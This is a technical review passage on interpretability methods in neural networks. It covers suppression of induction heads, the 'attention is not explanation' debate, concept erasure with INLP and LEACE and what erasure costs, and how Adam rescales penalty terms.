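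The answer is different for predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the random control and 3.76 for the model trained against copying. Repeated pairs make up almost a third of the text, so copying clearly helps a lot. But the 1.09 gap from the ordinary model probably overstates this benefit, because the model trained against copying had learned to predict that pairs would not repeat. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

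A similar confusion between sign and function had affected the earlier evidence on timing. Researchers had tracked in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, a measure that jumps when induction heads form. But this measure had mostly reflected copying. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that the model could have copied, the jump disappeared, and the ordinary model was statistically indistinguishable from the one trained against copying.

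Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, likewise intervened on the training data instead of the attention, in a model with only three million parameters. When they gave tokens that fit the induction pattern no weight in the loss, the heads were about a tenth as sensitive to that pattern. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, the induction heads developed sooner.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

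Researchers had met the same problem some years earlier in text classifiers built on an LSTM, a network that passes information from word to word. The LSTM produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the classifier bases its decision on that average. Researchers often presented the weights as an explanation of the decision. If *waste* received the most weight in a film review, for example, they took it to be the reason the model judged the review negative.

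Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on trained networks. The rank correlation between a word's attention weight and its gradient was only about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They then searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For a large share of texts, the difference was close to the maximum possible. In one negative review, they could shift the attention from *waste* to *was* and get the same prediction. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. Changing the attention for patients with the disease usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify it.

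Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, though they granted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this their main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and picked new ones freely for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce such weights.

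Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models from scratch, with the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

Here $\hat y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the predictions and attention weights of an ordinary model, and $\hat y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are those of the new model. TVD is the change in the predicted probability, and KL grows as the two sets of attention weights move apart. Training thus rewards the new model for making the same predictions with different attention. They plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention, which they measured with a distance that runs from 0 to about 0.69. The earlier the curve rises, the harder it is to change the attention without changing the predictions.

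The table shows two points on each curve. At the moderate setting, the distance was between 0.41 and 0.51. At the strong setting, it was 0.69, except on single sentences, where it was 0.62. F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Task | F1, ordinary | F1, moderate | Prediction change | F1, strong | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.643 | 0.069 |
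| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.872 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.821 | 0.036 |
| Sentiment, film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.885 | 0.039 |

Most of the curves rose late, which supports Jain and Wallace. On single sentences, attention could change almost without limit, and a model that weighted all words equally scored 0.822, nearly as well as the ordinary one. But Jain and Wallace's own points lay well below the curves, so choosing weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated how freely attention can vary. For patients with diabetes, the curve rose early, as expected if a few words matter.

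Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the altered weights still picked out useful words. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and combines the results using fixed weights from another model. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with weights from the ordinary LSTM and 0.700 with the altered weights, less than the 0.863 it scored when all words were weighted equally. The altered weights also lowered the score from 0.753 to 0.503 on the diabetes data and from 0.824 to 0.592 on single sentences. On the anaemia data, they did just as well as the ordinary weights.

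"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that attention had learned something real about which words matter, but that nobody should treat it as the only faithful account of a prediction. The paper argues that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

### Where the information went

The altered models still needed the same words, but they no longer had to attend to them directly. An LSTM can carry the content of *waste* into the hidden state of *was*, so the model can get that content by attending to *was*. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found strong signs of such spreading when they passed each hidden state through the classifier by itself. For many texts, nearly every word's hidden state gave almost the same confident prediction as the whole text, so the attention weights hardly mattered.

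They then made spreading harder by penalising the distance between each hidden state and the representation of its own word. On film reviews, shuffling the attention weights of an ordinary model cost 13.4 points of F1. With the added penalty it cost 43.3 points, although performance before shuffling was only about one point lower. They also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's training on models with another constraint, which made them predict hidden words as well as classify the text. In nearly every case, moving the attention now changed the predictions more. (They had doubts about that training method, since a model that must copy another's mistakes may be steered towards similar attention as well.)

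In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) directly compared finished and retrained networks. They pushed attention away from its original pattern, once with the trained network frozen and once by training a new one. The attention moved about equally far in both cases.

| Network and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
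| LSTM, single sentences | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| LSTM, newsgroup posts | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Transformer, single sentences | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The drops in the frozen column don't contradict Jain and Wallace, who kept only weights that preserved the prediction. Meister and colleagues infer that the retrained networks redistributed information across their hidden states. This inference assumes that both networks need the same information to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable for these tasks, but they didn't test it.

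They found a related effect when they forced attention onto fewer positions. As attention became more concentrated, the influence of the input words on a prediction became more evenly spread, although one might expect the prediction to depend on fewer words.

Most of this dispute concerned classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies the question in language models that write text. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then tests whether behaviour changed as predicted.

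### How to check for relocation

One check is to measure the feature in a second way that the penalty didn't target. Nrusimha and colleagues examined the weights, and Leavitt and Morcos searched for selectivity in combinations of neurons. This check can still fail if both measurements miss the same thing. For example, a second attention score that also measured only attention to the token after the earlier occurrence would have missed the shifted copying. Measuring attention at several offsets would have detected it.

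Internal measurements can also change while the function stays the same. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) altered an image network so that its score for similarity to another representation changed greatly, while its outputs on 512 images stayed nearly fixed. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks that were trained differently at first and then in the same way. They reached similar accuracy, but their deeper layers remained measurably different. An internal difference between a penalised network and an ordinary one may therefore reflect training history rather than loss of the function.

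Another check is to train a fresh probe on the penalised network. An old probe looks for the information where it used to be, and will miss it if it has merely moved to another direction. A fresh one can miss it too. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no answer $y$, coded as +1 or −1, in two neurons with values $u$ and $uy$, where $u$ is +1 or −1 at random. Multiplying them recovers $y$ exactly, since $u \times uy = y$. But the best logistic regression on the two neurons gives every input a probability of one half. A more flexible probe would find the answer, though it might also find information that the network never uses. (The same trouble arises when researchers erase a concept by training against a probe and a new probe can still read it.)

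The most direct check is to test the function itself. Şahin and colleagues found the shifted copying by asking the penalised models to repeat random sequences instead of relying on the attention score. Random sequences are a good choice because a model can predict the repeat only by copying. A repeated passage of ordinary prose is a weaker test, since a model can guess many of its words without copying.

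A function test covers only the inputs that researchers think to try. The penalty computed on random sequences suppressed the attention pattern on those sequences but left copying on natural text intact, so testing the model only on random sequences could have led to the wrong conclusion. Researchers can also define the function too narrowly. A model that no longer copies *National* exactly might still copy it from a variant with a leading space, which counts as a different token. Şahin and colleagues added their stricter version for this reason.

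Once a detour is known, researchers can penalise it too and see whether performance falls. Nrusimha and colleagues added a penalty on extreme values in each layer's outputs, which kept them from moving into the weights, and the model still performed competitively with both weights and activations in four bits. This result is much better evidence than the first that the extreme values are replaceable. When they instead constrained the weights directly, performance was much worse or training became unstable, so the effect of blocking a detour can depend on the method used. Şahin and colleagues did not run the corresponding experiment for induction heads, which would penalise attention to the shifted positions as well.

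## What does it cost to erase a concept, and does that cost show use?

Researchers can target the information itself instead of penalising one visible pattern and then checking whether its function has moved. *Concept erasure* changes a network's activations until a probe can no longer detect a chosen concept in them. When the concept is correlated with the right answer, removing every trace of it also removes some information about the answer. A drop in task performance after erasure therefore doesn't by itself show that the network had been using the concept.

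Erasing a concept can lower a network's accuracy even if the network never used that concept. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the two tend to appear together in X-rays. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital's collection of 19,237 chest X-rays, in which 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a network diagnoses collapsed lungs from the lung alone. Its diagnosis would still predict whether there is a tube, so erasing all information about tubes would also remove some information about collapsed lungs and make the diagnosis less accurate.

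### Training against a probe

One way to erase a concept is to train the network and a probe against each other. Let $Z$ be the representation to clean and $A$ the concept. The probe learns to predict $A$ from $Z$ by minimising its own loss, $L_{\text{probe}}$, while the rest of the network minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{probe}}.$$

A *gradient reversal layer* between the network and the probe trains both in a single backward pass. It passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the update that improves the probe also makes the concept harder to read from the network's activations. This is an ordinary training penalty with $P = -L_{\text{probe}}$.

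With the usual cross-entropy loss, if the probe could compute any function of $Z$ and were always fully trained, the penalty would be lowest exactly when $Z$ carried no information about a categorical concept. Real probes fall short of this. For instance, a linear probe misses a concept stored as the product of two neurons. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) point out in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* that the choice of loss can matter too. Suppose $A$ is 0 whenever $Z$ is 0, and +1 or −1 with equal probability whenever $Z$ is 1. A probe scored by squared error can do no better than always guessing 0, even though $Z$ reveals exactly when $A$ is 0.

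The network is also trained against only one probe, and a new probe may recover the concept better. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that gradient reversal did not remove all the information about a concept from the representation. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues argue against the method partly because of this leakage and partly because adversarial training produces a new network, whereas they wanted to study the original.

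### Projecting the concept out

The alternative is to edit the trained network's activations without changing the network itself. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe beats guessing the most common class. Deleting one direction is usually not enough, because several directions can each carry some information about the concept. For a concept with many classes, each round deletes one direction per class, so the number of deleted directions grows quickly.

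*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with one calculation. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. If the means are equal, a linear probe's average output is the same for every class, because its average output for a class is its output at the class's mean activation. Replacing the probe's outputs with that average gives a constant guess, and with a convex loss this replacement never raises the average loss.

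The LEACE formula makes the means equal while moving the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it is exact only on the data used to fit the formula. Suppose a neuron is 0 for nouns and +1 or −1 with equal probability for verbs. Both means are 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but the neuron's absolute value still identifies every verb. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses nonlinear probes to choose what to project away, which protects against more kinds of classifier. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept, without damaging the representation, is intractable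 unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

Like ablation, projection gives the later layers no chance to adjust, whereas gradient reversal does. Correlation between the concept and the answer affects both.

### Correlation sets a minimum cost

Let $Y$ be the label the network has to predict. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, $H(Y|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known, and the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $Y$. If $Z$ carries no information about $A$, then $I(A;Z) = 0$ and

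$$I(Y;Z) \;\le\; I(Y,A;Z) \;=\; I(A;Z) + I(Y;Z|A) \;=\; I(Y;Z|A) \;\le\; H(Y|A).$$

A representation that determined the label $Y$ would carry all $H(Y)$ bits of information about it. Perfectly erasing the concept $A$ leaves at most $H(Y|A)$ of those bits, so it removes at least $H(Y) - H(Y|A)$, which is the mutual information $I(Y;A)$.

Suppose the label $Y$ and the concept $A$ each take two equally common values and agree 90% of the time. Then $H(Y)$ is 1 bit and $H(Y|A)$ is about 0.47 bits, so erasing $A$ destroys at least 0.53 bits of information about $Y$. The derivation doesn't depend on how the network computes $Y$, so this minimum is the same whether or not the network uses $A$.

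The true minimum is even higher. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that when the input determines both $Y$ and $A$, the most a representation independent of $A$ can reveal about a two-valued label is

$$H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(A),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in how often $Y = 1$ occurs with and without the concept. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so only 0.2 bits can survive. The best representation has three values. It marks a tenth of each concept group as certainly $Y = 1$, marks another tenth of each group as certainly $Y = 0$, and leaves the other 80% unmarked. Among the unmarked cases the label is a coin toss, so accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

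For the X-rays, the formula gives a minimum loss of about 0.29 of the diagnosis's 0.65 bits. No setting of the weights avoids this loss, but it isn't evidence that the network uses information about tubes, because that information is a byproduct of an accurate diagnosis.

Zhao and colleagues also study partial erasure. They plot each possible representation by how much information it contains about $Y$ and about $A$, and show that the attainable points form a convex region, because one can always switch at random between two representations. At the opposite extreme from perfect erasure, a representation that keeps all the information about $Y$ must contain at least $I(A;Y)$ about $A$, which is 0.53 bits in the example. A probe that finds only this much information about $A$ therefore shows nothing about the network except that it encodes $Y$.

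### A probe for the concept also learns the task

In practice, erasure methods can do far more damage than the minimum needed to remove a concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, traced one cause to the probe. They proved that a probe may still rely on the task neurons even when the network stores the concept and the task in separate neurons and the concept neurons alone would be enough for a perfect probe.

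The reason is that many classifiers end up maximising their *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If the task feature happens to agree with the concept on those nearest examples, using it as well widens the margin. Here is a small case with one neuron for each feature:

| Concept neuron | Task neuron | Concept | Task label | Task neuron after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
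| 1 | 1 | + | + | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | − | − | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | + | − | −2 |
| −3 | 1 | − | + | 2 |

A probe that reads only the concept neuron and a probe that adds the two neurons are both always right, but the second has a larger margin (about 1.41 rather than 1), so training favors it. INLP therefore deletes the sum of the two neurons. A task classifier that read only the task neuron, and so never used the concept, can no longer tell the first two rows apart. If those rows make up 90% of the data in equal shares, its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. The deletion also fails to remove the concept, because the last two rows still differ in it, and what is left of the task neuron is now a mixture of both features.

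Kumar and colleagues tested this on language tasks by first training classifiers that had no reason to use the concept. One classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as *nobody*, and the classifier's training sentences contained none. They then fitted INLP on data in which the concept and the label agreed in a share κ of the examples, where κ = 0.5 means no correlation. Erasing the concept should not have affected the classifier, but at every κ above 0.5 its accuracy eventually dropped to chance. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

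The unavoidable loss of accuracy is too small to explain these drops. With balanced labels and κ = 0.8, a perfect eraser could leave the classifier with 70% accuracy, but INLP reduced accuracy to 50% on an artificial task with the same κ. Retraining the task classifier after each projection reduced the loss, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the reported datasets when κ was above 0.8.

Stopping early had a different drawback, because INLP had by then made one classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. In the artificial task, the label was whether a text contained number words, and the concept was the text's length. At κ = 0.8, by the time accuracy first fell, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure began.

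Adversarial training can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the network passes a single number to both the task classifier and the probe, and this number is either the task feature alone or the task feature mixed with a little of the concept. Kumar and colleagues show that the probe can be equally inaccurate in both cases while the mixture gives the task classifier a wider margin. Training then favours the mixture, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the concept is present.

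The experiments measured reliance on the concept by how much accuracy dropped on examples where the usual correlation fails. Adversarial training reduced this reliance on the contradiction task but didn't eliminate it at any penalty strength tested, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. It even made classifiers that initially didn't use the concept start using it. The probe's accuracy levelled off near κ, the score a probe would get by reading the task feature alone, instead of 50%. So a probe that still succeeds doesn't prove that the concept remains. This also makes leakage harder to interpret.

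Part of the disagreement is about what counts as erasure. Kumar and colleagues want to remove the features that the concept causes and keep the task features, even though the task features also predict the concept. INLP is meant to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the concept. When the concept and label are correlated, an eraser can't fully do this and still keep the task features.

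### Reading use from lost accuracy

Elazar and colleagues used erasure to test whether a model uses a property, a method they call *amnesic probing*. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In a second control, they added the property's true value back and fine-tuned the word-prediction layer, to check whether losing the property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy. BERT's accuracy before erasure was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

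| Property erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | After deleting random directions | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
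| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

They concluded that the first four properties are important for predicting words. The results for phrase boundaries are the most convincing part of the experiment. A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. BERT's last layer therefore contained the information, but BERT didn't need it to predict words.

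The large drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation leaves only 30. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, accuracy fell to 4.67% whether they erased grammatical role or deleted random directions. Restoring the property is also a lenient control, because the fine-tuned layer could use the property to make up for other damage. Adding the properties and fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

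Perfectly erasing part of speech would hurt word prediction however BERT arrived at its answer. A word almost determines its own part of speech, so no representation can identify the word while fully hiding its part of speech. This may help explain why accuracy fell more for some words than for others. With the words hidden, erasing the 12-class part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. English has few conjunctions, so knowing that a word is a conjunction gives most of the information needed to identify it. After the erasure, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with words such as *rotate*, *say* and *final*.

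Kumar and colleagues object that amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that their clean classifiers use the concept. The random control doesn't resolve this objection. Random directions seldom line up with task features, whereas a contaminated probe points towards them, so erasing a merely correlated concept can easily do more harm than random deletion.

### More precise erasers find smaller costs

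Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with more careful erasure methods. One of them, *mean projection*, deletes, for each class, the direction from its mean activation to the mean of all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that one mean projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the representation less. Each pair of columns below gives BERT's accuracy after erasure and after deleting the same number of random directions.

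| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For grammatical role, the apparent loss in performance fell from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE. In two of the three INLP tests, random deletion did more damage than erasing the concept, so those results were not evidence that the model uses it. The smaller losses with LEACE are better evidence because they clearly exceed the losses from random deletion.

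Even these costs reflect only the loss of linear access to the concept. After LEACE erased the 12-class part of speech, BERT still predicted the right word 90% of the time. A word's part of speech can be looked up from the word itself, so the information must still have been present in a form that linear probes can't detect.

The choice of eraser also changes where a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for part of speech in BERT with two erasers, INLP and LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, did little harm before layer 8 and had its greatest effect at layer 11.

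Erasing a concept at every layer can also raise the loss by more than the concept's absence explains. Using LEACE to erase part of speech at each layer in turn raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, and *LEACE* notes that using only this eraser would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 scored by a model that ignores context and predicts tokens purely by their frequency. A network that had learned to work without part of speech could at least match that model, so at least 0.54 bits of Pythia's increase must come from later layers receiving activations they hadn't adapted to.

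Random controls can also mislead, because twelve random directions may carry much less of a network's activity than twelve chosen ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) matched its random erasures to the real ones in energy as well as number of directions. At layer 11 of BERT, erasing negation shrank the distances between paired sentences by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the matched control. The paper also checked whether each erasure affected the tasks it should, and 8 of 11 checks passed. One check failed because the task, on which BERT already scored 96.3%, was too easy to reveal any harm.

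### Erasing only what the answer does not reveal

He and colleagues show that a version of this conflict also arises in linear erasure. A linear score for collapsed lungs may carry no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, yet still average higher for images with tubes because more of those patients have a collapsed lung. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so any useful linear score on the erased activations has to cancel that difference, for example by lowering the scores of images with tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score then depends on whether there is a tube. Unless the task and the concept are independent, no representation can keep a linear signal for the task while preventing linear probes from detecting the concept both overall and within each diagnosis.

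They derive an approximate formula for the price. Let β be the difference in the rate of collapsed lungs with and without tubes, here 0.77. Suppose the score is normally distributed and separates sick from healthy patients by $d$ standard deviations, whether or not they have tubes. After erasure, the chance that it ranks a sick patient with a tube above a healthy patient without one is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

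where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the score originally ranked 95% of such pairs correctly, it would now rank about 65% correctly. Those pairs make up 39% of all comparisons between sick and healthy patients in this collection, so the overall figure would fall from 95% to about 83%. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the predicted costs tracked the measured ones. This is useful for interpreting an erasure experiment, because researchers can calculate the cost to expect from correlation alone before they erase anything.

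To address this, He and colleagues propose erasing less. Their *task-conditional* version of LEACE removes only the differences between images with and without tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the linear accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of ordinary LEACE's. The drop in accuracy under this method is closer to the effect of losing the concept itself, though the method still gives no guarantee about nonlinear readers.

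Ordinary LEACE leaves such within-class differences behind, and a retrained classifier can detect them. In an experiment in *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158.

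Other recent methods try to preserve task performance during erasure. SPLINCE hides the concept from linear probes while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. He and colleagues point out that their proof still applies to it. For a two-valued concept, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, so SPLINCE mainly helps components that read the activations but can't be retrained. *MANCE* (2026) aims to spare other concepts by restricting edits to activations that natural inputs could produce.

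*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separates the task from the concept before erasing the concept. On four datasets, this step improved every eraser tested, raising accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The comparison covered only methods that kept linear leakage below 10%, so the gain did not come from erasing less. The original erasers had therefore lowered accuracy more than the data required, which means that the measured cost of erasure depends on the eraser as well as on the network and the task.

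### Choosing data on which the cost means something

The simplest way to avoid the floor is to remove the correlation between concept and label. If every combination of the two is equally common, $I(Y;A)$ is zero and perfect erasure need not reduce accuracy. Researchers can often arrange this by discarding examples from the larger groups, as long as they use the balanced data both to fit the eraser and to measure accuracy. In support of this approach, Kumar and colleagues found that the clean classifier on the contradiction task escaped collapse only when κ was 0.5.

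A further check is to run the same eraser on a clean classifier, one that never used the concept. If the clean classifier loses 10 points and the classifier under study loses 12, only the 2-point difference can count as evidence of use.

Testing on balanced data can show that a network uses a concept even when the concept alone doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose a network judges whether a verb agrees with its subject. It has to know whether the subject is singular or plural, but in balanced data, singular and plural subjects are equally likely to have a verb that agrees. Erasing the subject's number from an early layer, before the network compares the two words, would reduce its accuracy to chance. A correlation between the subject's number and the correct answer couldn't explain this drop, so it would be good evidence that the network uses grammatical number.

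The same erasure at the last layer would not lower accuracy, because by then the network needs only the result of the comparison. Adversarial training at a middle layer might not lower accuracy either, since the network could learn to make the comparison earlier. So if removing a concept at one layer leaves accuracy unchanged, the network doesn't need the concept at that layer, but it may still need it elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of phrase boundaries in BERT. With the words hidden, erasing the boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while erasure had the largest effect at the fifth to seventh layers.

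## Could the cost come from the optimiser or from lost capacity?

Even if a penalty removes the right feature and nothing takes its place, the loss can rise for reasons unrelated to the feature. The optimiser may handle the combined loss badly, or the penalty may damage parts of the network that serve other purposes.

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, divide a network's excess loss into an *approximation gap*, which no setting of the weights can avoid, and a *plasticity gap*, which a better setting would avoid but training has not closed. A similar split works for penalty experiments. Let $G_{\text{pen}}$ be how far the penalised network ends above the lowest task loss possible at its feature level ε, and $G_{\text{base}}$ how far the baseline ends above its own lowest loss. Then

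$$\text{measured cost} = C(\varepsilon) + G_{\text{pen}} - G_{\text{base}},$$

where $C(\varepsilon)$ is the ideal suppression cost. If the measured cost is 0.25, $G_{\text{pen}}$ is 0.18 and $G_{\text{base}}$ is 0.03, the ideal cost is only 0.10. Experiments can show whether the two gaps are likely to be large. Needlessly silenced neurons belong in $G_{\text{pen}}$ too, since the best network without the feature would keep them working.

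### How Adam rescales a penalty

Most large networks train with Adam or a variant of it, which gives every weight its own step size. At each step, Adam takes the gradient of the total loss, $g = \nabla L + \lambda \nabla P$, and updates a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

It then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, leaving aside a small constant and a correction for the first steps. The average $m$ splits into a task part and a penalty part, but $v$ does not. Zheng and Song (2026), in *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, write the update for a loss with several terms this way. For a penalty it becomes

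$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m_{\text{task}}}{\sqrt{v}} - \eta\,\frac{\lambda\, m_P}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

The optimiser therefore divides the penalty's push on a weight by the typical size of that weight's whole gradient. Suppose the penalty contributes a steady gradient of 0.01 to each of two weights, $a$ and $b$. The task gradient averages zero on both, but from batch to batch it jumps between about +10 and −10 on $a$, and between about +0.1 and −0.1 on $b$. With η = 0.001, the penalty moves $a$ by about 0.000001 per step and $b$ by about 0.0001. If both start at 1, $b$ reaches zero after about 10,000 steps, while $a$ has lost only a tenth of its value after 100,000. A feature that depends on $a$ would seem to resist the penalty, even though the task gradient does not, on average, oppose the penalty on either weight.

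Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) identified this problem in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* for the most common penalty, the one on squared weights. Under Adam, weights with large gradients shrink less than the penalty's formula implies. Their solution, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of both averages and shrinks the weights in a separate step. On image classification, it lowered test error by 15% relative to Adam with the penalty in the loss. AdamW is now standard, but it separates only weight decay, so a feature penalty that a researcher adds to the loss still passes through Adam's averages.

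Rosseau and colleagues apply the same separation to a more complicated penalty:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m_{\text{task}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{task}}}} - \eta\,\lambda \nabla P.$$

*SLORR* (2026) gives a similar procedure for a penalty that encourages low-rank weight matrices.

Separating the penalty makes its push more even, but it also changes where training ends. With the penalty in the loss, Adam, like plain gradient descent, stops only where $\nabla L = -\lambda \nabla P$. Its rescaling affects how quickly training reaches such a point and which one it reaches, so longer training may solve the problem. With a separate step, training stops where $\nabla L = -\lambda \sqrt{v_{\text{task}}}\, \nabla P$, so the effective penalty on $a$ is 100 times as strong as on $b$. Loshchilov and Hutter prove a version of this result for weight decay with fixed step sizes. The ideal-case bound on how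 much removing a feature raises task loss no longer applies, because it uses the nominal λ, but researchers can still compare how much of the feature remains and how high the task loss is.

Rescaling can also make a penalty look too costly. If the penalty's gradient on a weight is 10 and the task's is 0.1, the penalty dominates $\sqrt{v}$ and makes the task's part of each step about 100 times smaller. The network then learns the task more slowly, whether or not it needs the feature. Rosseau and colleagues warn about this kind of interference, as do Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, who study reinforcement learning. (Both groups named their optimiser AdamO.)

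### A fixed λ is not a steady push

The balance between the task and the penalty also changes during training. *CARE-WM* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a simulated environment will change, trained with a penalty that pushes its representations towards a normal distribution. The penalty strength was fixed at 0.09. In the first five passes through the data, the task gradient and the weighted penalty gradient were about the same size. In passes 26 to 50, the weighted penalty gradient was larger, with a median size of 0.210 compared with 0.150 for the task gradient.

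Under Adam, the sizes of the raw gradients don't show how far each term moves the weights. Zheng and Song instead measure each term's share of the update:

$$R_P = \frac{\lVert \Delta\theta_P \rVert}{\lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{task}} \rVert + \lVert \Delta\theta_P \rVert}.$$

They trained a network to solve a differential equation, with one loss term for the equation and another for the boundary values. Over 10,000 steps, the two terms' shares changed gradually, then in sudden spikes, and finally settled with one term dominant. Recording $R_P$ in a penalty experiment would show whether the penalty was moving the weights at all. A feature that survives while $R_P$ stays at 0.001 has hardly been tested against the penalty.

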